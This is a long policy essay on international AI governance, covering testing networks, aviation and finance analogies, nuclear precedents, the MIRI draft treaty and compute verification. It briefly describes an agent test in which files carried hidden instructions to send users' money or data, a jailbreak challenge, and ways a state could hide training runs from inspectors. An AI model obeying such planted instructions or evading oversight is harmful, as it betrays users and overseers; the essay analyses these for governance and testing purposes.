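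A network of government testing bodies moves faster. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The American member's name no longer includes "Safety" either, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* gives it as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

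The network has run three joint tests. One of the first two examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third, which the network published in July 2025, tested AI agents. It had two parts, one led by Singapore on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and one led by the UK on cyberattacks (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026).

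In Singapore's part of the testing, the testers gave two AI agents 158 tasks in English and eight other languages. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or private data to a stranger. The tools were simulated, so mistakes could not hurt anybody. An agent failed if it carried out any part of a harmful act or refused an innocent task. Human annotators and two other AI models judged the results, and the testers measured how often the models disagreed with the annotators.

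Seah and colleagues do not name the models they tested. They say the participants cared less about the results than about learning how to test agents. This is useful groundwork for any later agreement, since developers are unlikely to accept a limit on capability if two governments can test the same model and get different answers. But the network cannot demand a model from a company, fail one or delay its release. The published lists of participants for the language and agent tests do not include the United States, and China is not a member of the network.

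The members are not asking for such powers either. They completed their first guidance on best practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In October the institute, the UK's member, wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers. It wants to work out good practice with them, which could later inform formal standards. Companies therefore play a large part in writing the standards but are not required to follow them.

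### How aviation and finance give standards force

Aviation has the best-known international standards that countries actually follow. ICAO, a UN agency with 193 member states, writes standards for aircraft, crews and airports. Each country licenses its own airlines, and ICAO audits how well the country's regulator does its job. Other countries then decide whether to let that country's airlines in. In early 2015, ICAO's auditors found serious gaps in how Thailand supervised its airlines. Within months, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and in December the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which prevented Thai airlines from adding American routes.

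Ho and colleagues suggest a similar rule for AI, under which states would refuse imports from any country that a Governance Organization had not certified. One advantage is that the organization would audit regulators, so it would not need to see companies' secrets. At first, however, many countries would have little for it to audit. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries in 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

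The comparison has two larger weaknesses. First, an aircraft has to land, so the destination country can see it and turn it away. A model that a developer uses only for its own research never crosses a border, and people can download open-weight models from abroad without permission. An import rule would therefore control release but not the pace of development, much like the test for entry to the US market that Hassabis has proposed. Second, governments want their own airlines to avoid crashes, but a government that wants its AI companies to win may be happy with a lax regulator.

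Standards can reach countries that never joined the body that wrote them, as they have in finance. The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has about 40 members and no founding treaty, yet more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards. Foreign experts assess each one, and FATF publishes a "grey list" of those with serious weaknesses and a shorter list of high-risk countries. Banks treat business with listed countries as riskier, which makes it slower and more expensive. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. FATF grey-listed the United Arab Emirates, which is not a member in its own right, in March 2022 and removed it two years later after reforms.

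An AI list could work the same way if chip sellers, cloud providers and insurers treated developers in listed countries as a risk. Private companies would then do most of the enforcement. But a listing is powerful only against a country that needs what the others can withhold. North Korea, which has little to lose, has been on FATF's high-risk list for more than a decade. The United States would be hard to pressure over AI because American companies supply much of what the others would withhold. A small group of rich states that listed everyone else would also face complaints that it had no right to make the rules.

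### What inspectors can examine and what they cannot compel

Altman's comparison with the IAEA has made an inspection agency the most familiar of these proposals. The IAEA's safeguards mainly follow nuclear material. Countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons declare what material they hold. Inspectors measure it, take samples, and use seals and cameras to check that nobody has moved any between visits. They try to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which is roughly enough for a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium.

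Nuclear inspections originally worked well only at sites that governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons program, partly at a site they had regularly visited. Since 1997, an additional protocol has given inspectors access to more places, but only in countries that accept it.

The IAEA cannot force entry to a site or punish anyone. Its board can report a breach to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each have a veto. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) the next month and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The five countries with a veto are also the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognizes, and they accept inspection only voluntarily, at sites they choose. An AI agency that copied this arrangement could not require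 inspections in the United States or China, where most frontier developers are.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) seeks a stronger way to obtain compliance. Each country would first regulate its own developers by requiring risk assessments before the largest training runs, better security, reports on data center use, and independent tests before release. An International AI Agency would harmonize and monitor these national systems. Like the IAEA, it would promote research and share the technology's benefits, which gives countries without frontier developers a reason to join.

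Belfield also proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a country could import the most advanced AI chips only if the agency had certified its regulation. Every chip would have a unique identity in a registry, and random audits would check that it was still where it should be. He thinks this could work better than nuclear export controls because fewer companies are involved in the supply chain. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while the sensitive nuclear goods under export control have between 6 and 59 each. The agency could also focus on 5 to 10 of the world's largest companies.

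How well this deters cheating depends on how much a country needs the chips. A country that imports all its advanced chips would face a heavy penalty, and a heavy penalty can make up for weak inspection, as it could between two developers. China's penalty will shrink as it learns to make its own chips, and inspections would then have to improve. The bargain also does nothing to make the United States comply, because American companies design most of the chips.

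Belfield assumes that progress will continue to depend on very large amounts of computing power, and he accepts that his case is weaker if it does not. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $10 million in four years. Inspectors at the largest data centers could still monitor the most advanced models, but they would miss newly trained models that match the dangerous ones of four years earlier.

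Time is another difficulty. Belfield expects the agency to grow out of the testing network in stages, ending with trial inspections of data centers, and says the institutions he proposes may take years or decades to build. Two years later, the network is still working on measurement methods. An agency developing at this speed could not deal with the swarm of AI agents that Amodei fears within 6 to 12 months.

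### Sharing research and controlling it

Supporters of joint research often mention CERN, which twelve European states founded in 1954 to build accelerators that none of them could easily afford alone. Its convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. The convention does not stop anyone from building accelerators elsewhere, and the United States has built several. CERN can share all its results because its members lose nothing when others learn about a new particle.

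A joint AI laboratory that published its methods would speed up every developer, including those that took no precautions. One that kept them secret would be safer, but it would need guards, clearances and rules about who may join, and it would have little in common with CERN beyond shared funding. The CERN comparison suits the AI Safety Project better, at least for findings that make models safer without making them more capable. But CERN owns its accelerators, whereas companies own the frontier models, and Ho and colleagues worry that the project would not get enough access to them. The project might also draw safety researchers away from the laboratories where they are most useful.

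The Frontier AI Collaborative would share finished AI systems instead of research. Ho and colleagues compare it to Gavi, a partnership that negotiates bulk vaccine purchases for poorer countries. It could obtain models from the frontier companies, adapt them to languages and needs that the market neglects, and offer them to countries that agree to regulate AI strictly. But many countries lack the infrastructure and training to benefit from AI. The most capable models are also useful for attacks as well as for medicine, so the Collaborative might have to exclude states that would misuse them, which could include some of the states whose cooperation it most needs.

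### A single laboratory

Belfield proposes going further, with a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that would carry out the largest training runs at well-protected sites. He argues that such runs will soon be too expensive for nearly everyone. GPT-4 used about 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he thinks another 10,000-fold increase is possible by 2030. A training run that large would require tens of millions of high-end chips, about 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. The partnership would start with a pilot project, grow gradually, absorb the remaining projects and finally reach agreements with adversaries.

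Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis went further in 2023 and proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium. It would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. Companies could still build narrow systems but not frontier ones. The consortium would end the race by leaving only one developer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a single team has no reason to skip precautions because it has no rivals. The proposal does not address the hardest part, which is whether states would agree to such a moratorium.

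The United States made a similar proposal for atomic energy in 1946. In March, a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, published a plan for an Atomic Development Authority that would own or control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The committee's advisers, led by David Lilienthal, thought inspection alone would fail, because a national plant for peaceful use looks much like one for making bombs, so inspectors would have to guess at its owner's intentions. If the Authority alone were allowed to run such plants, the discovery of a national one would itself be a clear warning.

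Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the UN in June, adding punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted all countries to ban and destroy the bombs before they agreed on controls, and it insisted on keeping the veto. It also expected the Americans and their friends to outvote it in the Authority. Under the plan, it would have had to open its territory to inspection and stop its own program while the United States still had bombs and knew how to make more. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan got no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

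International ownership offers the same advantage for AI. If only one laboratory could lawfully do the largest training runs, inspectors who found such a run anywhere else would not have to decide whether it was safe. Finding a large data center would be weaker evidence of a violation than finding a uranium enrichment plant would have been in 1946, because ordinary businesses need large data centers and have no use for uranium enrichment. Belfield's partnership also has the political defect of Baruch's plan. It leaves agreement with adversaries until last, after the United States and its allies have combined their projects, and China would have as much reason to refuse as the Soviet Union did.

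### Who would control it

A single laboratory might end the race but put the most powerful technology under one organisation's control. Whoever controlled the laboratory, whether its directors, the host government or a group of staff, could use its systems to dominate everyone else. Thieves would also have only one target. Belfield replies that the realistic alternatives are projects run by large technology companies or by single states, and that a joint project would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than either. He may be right about misuse by a company, but his claim is less convincing for states outside the project, which would see an American-led alliance with a near monopoly.

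The usual protection is to require many members to consent to important decisions, but this can paralyze the body. If each of ten members independently objected to one decision in ten, a unanimity rule would block about 65% of decisions. That may be acceptable for decisions to train a riskier model, since the default is to wait, but it is dangerous for decisions to shut one down. A sensible rule would therefore make it hard to start training and easy to shut a model down, perhaps with shutdown controls in several countries so that the host could not override them. But any member that was falling behind outside the laboratory could then abuse its power to stop the work.

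McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, criticizes the UN over a different concentration of power. He notes that the UN panel recognizes how few companies and countries control the computing power, data and talent behind AI, but still wants AI to spread quickly to health, education and farming in poorer countries. That depends on investment by the same companies, and McNeil fears it would make those countries more dependent on them. His objection applies strongly to the Frontier AI Collaborative, which might obtain its models from frontier developers. It applies less to an inspection agency, which could restrain those developers without buying anything from them.

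### One authority or several

Many specialists no longer expect a single body to do all these tasks. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts a "regime complex", in which several institutions with different members overlap and none has authority over the rest. Climate policy already works like this, with treaties, the IPCC, development funds, the G20, and coalitions of cities and companies. The paper argues that the same approach suits AI because governments have to make progress on science, access and security at the same time, can choose different partners for different problems, and can begin with voluntary principles instead of waiting years for a treaty.

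The paper accepts that overlapping bodies can duplicate one another's work and leave gaps that none of them covers. Countries that dislike one body can also go to another or create a rival. Both problems are already visible. According to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026), the UN panel found more than 40 AI governance frameworks and ethical guidelines that were fragmented, inconsistent and rarely tested to see whether they work.

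China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement a year later (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). It will have its headquarters in Shanghai. The founders include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Indonesia. Arab 48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) also lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, and puts the totals at ten African and twelve Asian states. None of the founders named in these reports belongs to the testing network that Britain coordinates.

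The organization's stated aims are to promote cooperation and to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) mentions no power to inspect developers, set binding limits or penalize members, so for now it looks like a forum with a secretariat. It could still become the place where many developing countries get their AI standards and systems. The agreement commits it to the UN Charter and Guterres attended the signing, so it need not be hostile to the UN. But if it and the Western network produced different tests, a Chinese and an American developer could each pass their own side's test and distrust the other's result.

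Several bodies can work well for research, advice and access to AI, where duplication wastes money but does little harm. But a single frontier developer outside a limit on the pace of development can be enough to restart the race. Governments could therefore leave most tasks to different organizations but use one set of measurements and one group of inspectors for the limit. The international standards committee and the UN panel are small starting points for the measurements, since neither is aligned with the United States or China. No existing body provides a similar starting point for the inspectors.

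## Treaties that would limit or halt development

No existing international body for AI has the job of slowing its development. A few researchers have drafted treaties that would do so, and the most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop progress toward superintelligence until the world can build it safely, which they think could take decades. Their draft has 15 articles with commentary, and they describe its numbers as best guesses that need further study.

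### What the draft would prohibit

Under Article I, each state promises not to develop or deploy superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its territory from doing so. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that ability, so the draft presumes that any unauthorized development above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence.

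The main limits apply to training compute. The last column of the table shows how long 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips would take to reach each limit, assuming they run at half their top speed.

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | About a week |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing | Up to two years |
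| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | More than two years |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited | More than ten weeks |

For training runs in the middle band, a developer must show inspectors its code and data, and may use only techniques on an approved list. The ban starts at less computing power than the leading models of 2025 used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about three times the permitted amount, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 existing models over the limit. Governments could not recall the open-weight ones, so people could keep using them, but the agreement would allow little further training. The coalition could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do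 before training it.

Articles V to VII deal with chips. Within 120 days, every state must bring any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a declared facility. Owners keep their chips and can still run existing models for customers. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory onward and could cap annual production, to prevent any country from stockpiling chips and then leaving. If inspectors cannot tell what a facility's chips are doing, the operator must switch them off.

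Like any fixed cap on compute, these limits would weaken as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold improvement each year. At that rate, in four years the 16 chips in the table could do in nine days what now takes them two years. Article VIII therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to prohibit. States could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research, and would have to punish people who conducted it. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. It will be hard to separate this work from restricted research, because a more efficient way to train a drug-discovery model may work just as well for a general-purpose one.

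### Outsiders, cheats and the way in

The draft treats countries that stay out as a proliferation risk. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another but not to outsiders. Even a member could buy chipmaking equipment only if the United States and China both agreed, because a country might join, build factories and then withdraw.

A state that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation within five days and then take the matter to an Executive Council, which can call for sanctions or require the offender to give up hardware. As a last resort, Article XII allows any member to sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb a data center, whether or not the target has joined. The attacker must state its purpose publicly and stop when the threat is over, and the other members promise not to retaliate. A nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise after an attack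 on its own territory.

The Council's rules also favor its members, which at first are only the United States and China. They decide by consensus, so either could block a surprise inspection of its own sites and probably a ruling against itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it. Because of these vetoes, the draft's penalties would work best against weaker states. To police each other, Washington and Beijing would rely mainly on their own intelligence services and the threat of force.

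Scher and colleagues do not expect anyone to sign the full agreement at once, and they sketch one possible path in stages. The two governments would start with a joint declaration and a pledge not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In the second stage they would set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, and warn each other before large training runs. In the third they would negotiate the limits while testing ways to check compliance, and the full agreement would follow. The hotline that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 resembles the secure channels in the second stage.

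The limits would stay until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Possible conditions for lifting them include a multi-year record of solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. Governments might add other conditions, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment.

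### Would it have worked, and would anyone have signed?

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments put it into effect then. They added that advances in AI could weaken it, and a year later that warning looks justified. The draft lets people run existing models because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to speed up AI research much. Scher and colleagues write that once a model can substantially automate AI development, governments have to control what models do as well as how developers train them. By mid-2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. The research ban would presumably cover work by AI systems, but inspectors would then have to distinguish prohibited research from ordinary programming in a data center that handles both.

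They say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to halt development. They predict that leaders would act if they understood the danger, but offer little evidence for this. Leaders who accepted the danger would still face the assurance problem.

### Permission with conditions

A less restrictive treaty could let development continue under supervision. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the existing proposals in March 2025 and recommended a "conditional AI safety treaty". Developers above a set compute threshold would have to submit to audits of their models, information security and management. A network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The MIRI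 draft, by contrast, would not let anyone continue until the world has solved the problem.

Agreeing on the threshold would be difficult. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would start regulating models at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a 10,000-fold range. If methods improve threefold a year, that range equals more than eight years of progress.

The assessments are a bigger problem, because they would decide whether development stops. The UK's institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. They cannot easily prove danger either, since a model that answers hard questions about biology may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. The treaty's strictness would therefore depend on who has the burden of proof. Auditors who had to show that a model is dangerous could rarely stop anyone. But if developers had to give positive evidence of safety,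 as two of the researchers in the review demand, few could do so at present, and the conditional treaty would become almost as strict as a ban. The treaty also relies on institutes with the power to halt a company's work, which the members of today's testing network neither have nor want.

### When should the limits end?

Almost everyone who wants to limit AI also expects it to bring large benefits eventually, so most proposals need a way for the limits to end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked for precedents in eight sets of agreements on weapons and the environment, including the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement. None of them has a provision that ends the whole treaty once a specified goal is achieved. Their provisions for ending mostly cover how long the treaty lasts and how a dissatisfied member can leave.

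Finke argues that members of an AI treaty must agree on why they are limiting AI as well as on the limit itself. A government that signed because it feared rogue AI might be satisfied once researchers could align very capable models, but one that signed to protect jobs would still want a plan for displaced workers. The two could cooperate for years and then disagree about whether the treaty had achieved its purpose.

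Finke distinguishes conditions that relax a limit, for instance by raising the compute cap one step, from those that end the agreement. The table gives four candidates' ratings on two of the criteria.

| Condition | Tracks the real risk | Easy to verify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | High | Developers can prepare to race as soon as it passes |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Weak evidence about stronger models, and anyone who wants the limits to stay can cause an incident |
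| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | States may never create it, and a state whose membership is required can hold up the rest |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Nobody has defined "enough" |

An example from Finke shows how governments could relax a limit too early if they made the decision depend on safety tests. In one study, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

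Finke therefore recommends putting the limits in place first and working out the conditions later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This favors any member that wants to resume development, since it only has to withhold its consent. The MIRI draft, by contrast, favors keeping the limits. It has no end date, and permanent changes to the thresholds need the consent of both the United States and China, so either could keep the limits in force indefinitely. Which default someone prefers will depend on whether they worry more about extreme danger from AI or about a permanent freeze.

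### What one withdrawal does to the rest

States rarely sign an important security treaty without a right to withdraw, but a withdrawal can make the treaty a bad deal for the remaining members. Finke would let a member leave after an extraordinary event, with four months' notice. The fastest frontier data center so far took about that long to build, so members could respond if a country outside the treaty began to catch up. If no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would not include a right to withdraw.

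Scher and colleagues worry more about the remaining members, because one country's departure could lead others to leave. Their draft treaty requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Without that rule, a state could start a huge training run on the day it left, because the draft lets members keep their chips. But a government that wants to leave in order to race has a strong reason to refuse to give up this hardware, and the only remedies would then be sanctions and force.

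Some treaties end when one member leaves, while others continue without it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the number and size of large warships, would end for all members if any one of them gave notice that it was leaving. Japan did so in December 1934, and the limits expired two years later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty continued to bind its other members after North Korea left in 2003. An AI treaty could probably also survive the loss of a small country. If the United States or China withdrew, however, the treaty would probably collapse, whatever its text said, because the other would not keep to limits that its main rival had abandoned.

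### Have major powers ever given up a weapon they needed?

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) raises the most serious historical objection. It compares three ways for states to control a technology that could shift the balance of power. Under non-proliferation, a few powers keep the technology and prevent others from getting it. Under verified limits, those powers also restrict themselves and accept checks on their compliance. Under an international monopoly, one body controls the most advanced work.

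Non-proliferation has the best record because it requires the least of powerful states. It preserves their lead, and goods that cross borders are easier to track than what a rival does at home. Cheating also matters less, since the tenth country to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first. Verified limits would address more of the risks from AI, but Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring, but countries would have to give up some sovereignty. They conclude that it is too early to say which of the three approaches is most feasible for AI.

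The MIRI draft combines non-proliferation for non-members with verified limits on its members, including the United States and China. The objection therefore applies to the draft's most important part, the limits on members.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is an apparent counterexample, since the major powers signed it and it bans development as well as stockpiling. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that these powers gave up very little, because germs could spread to the attacker's own side and nuclear weapons were a better deterrent. British analysts thought biological weapons would have a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb". The treaty has no inspection system, but governments signed anyway because they did not consider a violation critical to their security. The Soviet Union then ran a vast secret program, which Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged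 in 1992. Moscow evidently valued these weapons more than the British did, which weakens the claim that they were unimportant. But because Moscow also cheated on a large scale, the case offers little encouragement for banning weapons that states really want.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, also of 1972, is a better precedent for restraint. The United States and the Soviet Union limited themselves to two missile-defense sites each, later reduced to one. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the defenses of the time would not have changed the strategic balance, and that the United States withdrew once the technology began to look viable. The timing supports them, but they describe the treaty as a limit on deployment, when it also banned the development and testing of missile defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. The two rivals accepted that restriction for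 30 years and checked on each other largely by satellite. They could accept it because they still had thousands of offensive missiles to deter an attack, so the treaty does not meet the "no substitute" test either. The day after the American withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia responded by announcing that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a treaty to reduce nuclear warheads.

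Both cases broadly support the objection, though it is partly circular. If everyone gives up a weapon early, they never find out how powerful it could have been, so it is easy to say afterward that nobody needed it. Scher and colleagues claim only that precedents show such mechanisms are feasible, not that they will work. The Washington Naval Treaty, one of their precedents, is perhaps the closest to a counterexample, because navies scrapped dozens of their most powerful ships, but they could still build cruisers, submarines and aircraft.

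Proponents have a better answer based on the technology itself. Biological weapons were easier to give up partly because they endangered whoever used them, and MIRI says superintelligence would likewise endanger whoever built it. Whether American and Chinese leaders would agree to a treaty depends on what they expect to gain by racing instead, which cannot be determined from the history of earlier treaties.

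### Cost, present powers and policing

A halt could deprive people of better medicines and other benefits for decades. Scher and colleagues accept this, along with losses for industry and financial markets and the end of the American lead in AI. They argue that people could keep using today's models and developing specialized ones, and that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. In a 2023 survey they cite, however, only 38% of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more.

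A shorter halt would have smaller downsides. Scher and colleagues at MIRI agree that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want a treaty that can last longer in case alignment proves very hard. Some developers hope to shorten the work by having AI do the alignment research. The MIRI team considers this a gamble, since early systems may be too weak to solve the problem or may not be trustworthy enough to work on it, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. But their own plan would also limit safety research, because researchers could not study how stronger models fail if developers were prevented from building them. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would make that kind of research possible.

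The objection that a treaty would lock in present powers is strongest against non-proliferation, and Emery-Xu and colleagues see no way to avoid a divide between countries with advanced AI and those without it. Guaranteed access to the economic benefits could soften that divide. The MIRI draft is fairer in that its training limits also bind the United States and China, but it distributes authority less fairly. Its Executive Council can amend the treaty without a vote of the other members, who may only make recommendations. Scher and colleagues say that a small council can act faster and could expand later. They also argue that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. That is a good reason to want some treaty, but it doesn't explain why Brazil or India should accept one that two other countries can rewrite.

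Governments would also have to monitor data centers and track researchers, and they could abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues respond that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and multilateral control as safeguards. They also argue that the research ban is the less intrusive choice, because ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous if methods kept improving, and governments might then try to monitor those too.

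This argument is sound if the ban stops progress, but it would place heavy restrictions on what scientists may discuss. The nuclear precedent for such restrictions is also legally uncertain. American law treats certain nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government sued a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether that rule violates freedom of speech.

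## How compliance could be checked

Any agreement to slow down needs a way for each party to check that the others are complying, because even heavy penalties cannot deter cheating that nobody can detect. The checks have to cover where advanced AI chips are, how they are used, and what researchers are working on. Chips get the most attention because they are expensive, specialized and hard to make, while data and methods leave little physical trace.

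*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies four ways for a developer to cheat. It could lie about what a computation did, openly declare one that breaks the rules and hope nobody notices, leave one out of its declarations, or run one in an undeclared data center. The developer needs only one of these to work, so a system of checks is about as effective as its weakest part.

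### The size of a hidden training run

The size of a prohibited training run mostly determines how hard it is to hide. An Nvidia H100 chip performing 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second would complete about 3.1×10²¹ operations in 90 days. Dividing the total operations in a run by that figure gives the number of chips needed to finish it in that time. Each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts (kW), including its share of the surrounding equipment.

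| Training run | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | About 32,000 | 45 megawatts (MW) |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, where the MIRI draft's ban begins | About 320 | 0.45 MW |
| 10²² FLOP, where its monitoring begins | About 3 | 4.5 kW |

These figures are rough. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that 100,000 H100s draw about 150 MW, or 1.5 kW each, while other researchers use about 1 kW. Chips also work more than twice as fast at lower numerical precision, which is why 16 of them could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in the two years given earlier rather than the five years implied here.

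### Finding the chips

A chip register would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is. The easiest place to start is the factory, because so few companies are involved. TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those processors need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site (*How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). This would work even for small violations because inspectors would not have to recognize the building where the chips end up.

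Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organization, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners but located the buildings for only 15% of the total. Epoch looked only for large sites, and other records could explain many of the missing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect on the order of a million to remain unaccounted for, enough for about 31 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

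Smuggled chips would be missing from a register, and a government that expected a treaty could secretly stockpile chips in advance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) still recommends tracking chips over searching for rogue data centers. Baker and colleagues, like Belfield, would check a random sample of the chips.

Satellites can help find large sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can mostly detect sites with 10,000 or more H100s, which use about 10 MW, if nobody is trying to hide them. Such a site may occupy only 2,000 square meters, but it needs large cooling towers or chillers, which are unusual for such a small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container. This evidence comes from a single study, in which a classifier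 detected every data center above 10 MW but missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records offer separate evidence, because a data center draws nearly constant power day and night, though so do smelters, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines. Inspectors would need the utility's cooperation, and an owner could stay out of its records by generating power on site. Satellites are also much less reliable when an owner deliberately hides a site. Teague and colleagues consider underwater data centers unlikely, mainly because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs. They worry more about underground sites and ones disguised as other industries. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

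Hiding a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 32,000 chips would therefore be difficult but not impossible. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 320 chips would be easy to miss among the 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide that draw more than 0.1 MW. A cheat could also do the larger run on fewer chips over a longer time. A 10 MW site would finish it in about 13 months, though a 1 MW site would take 11 years.

### Thresholds that have to fall

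Better methods weaken a compute threshold over time, but how fast is uncertain. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The table shows how soon a much smaller 90-day training run could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today.

| Size of the run | At threefold a year | At 60-fold a year |
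|---|---|---|
| 10 MW, where satellites start to miss sites | 16 months | 4 months |
| 0.45 MW, the same as a 10²⁴ FLOP run today | 4 years | 14 months |
| 16 H100s, the most that the MIRI draft allows outside monitored sites | 7 years | 22 months |

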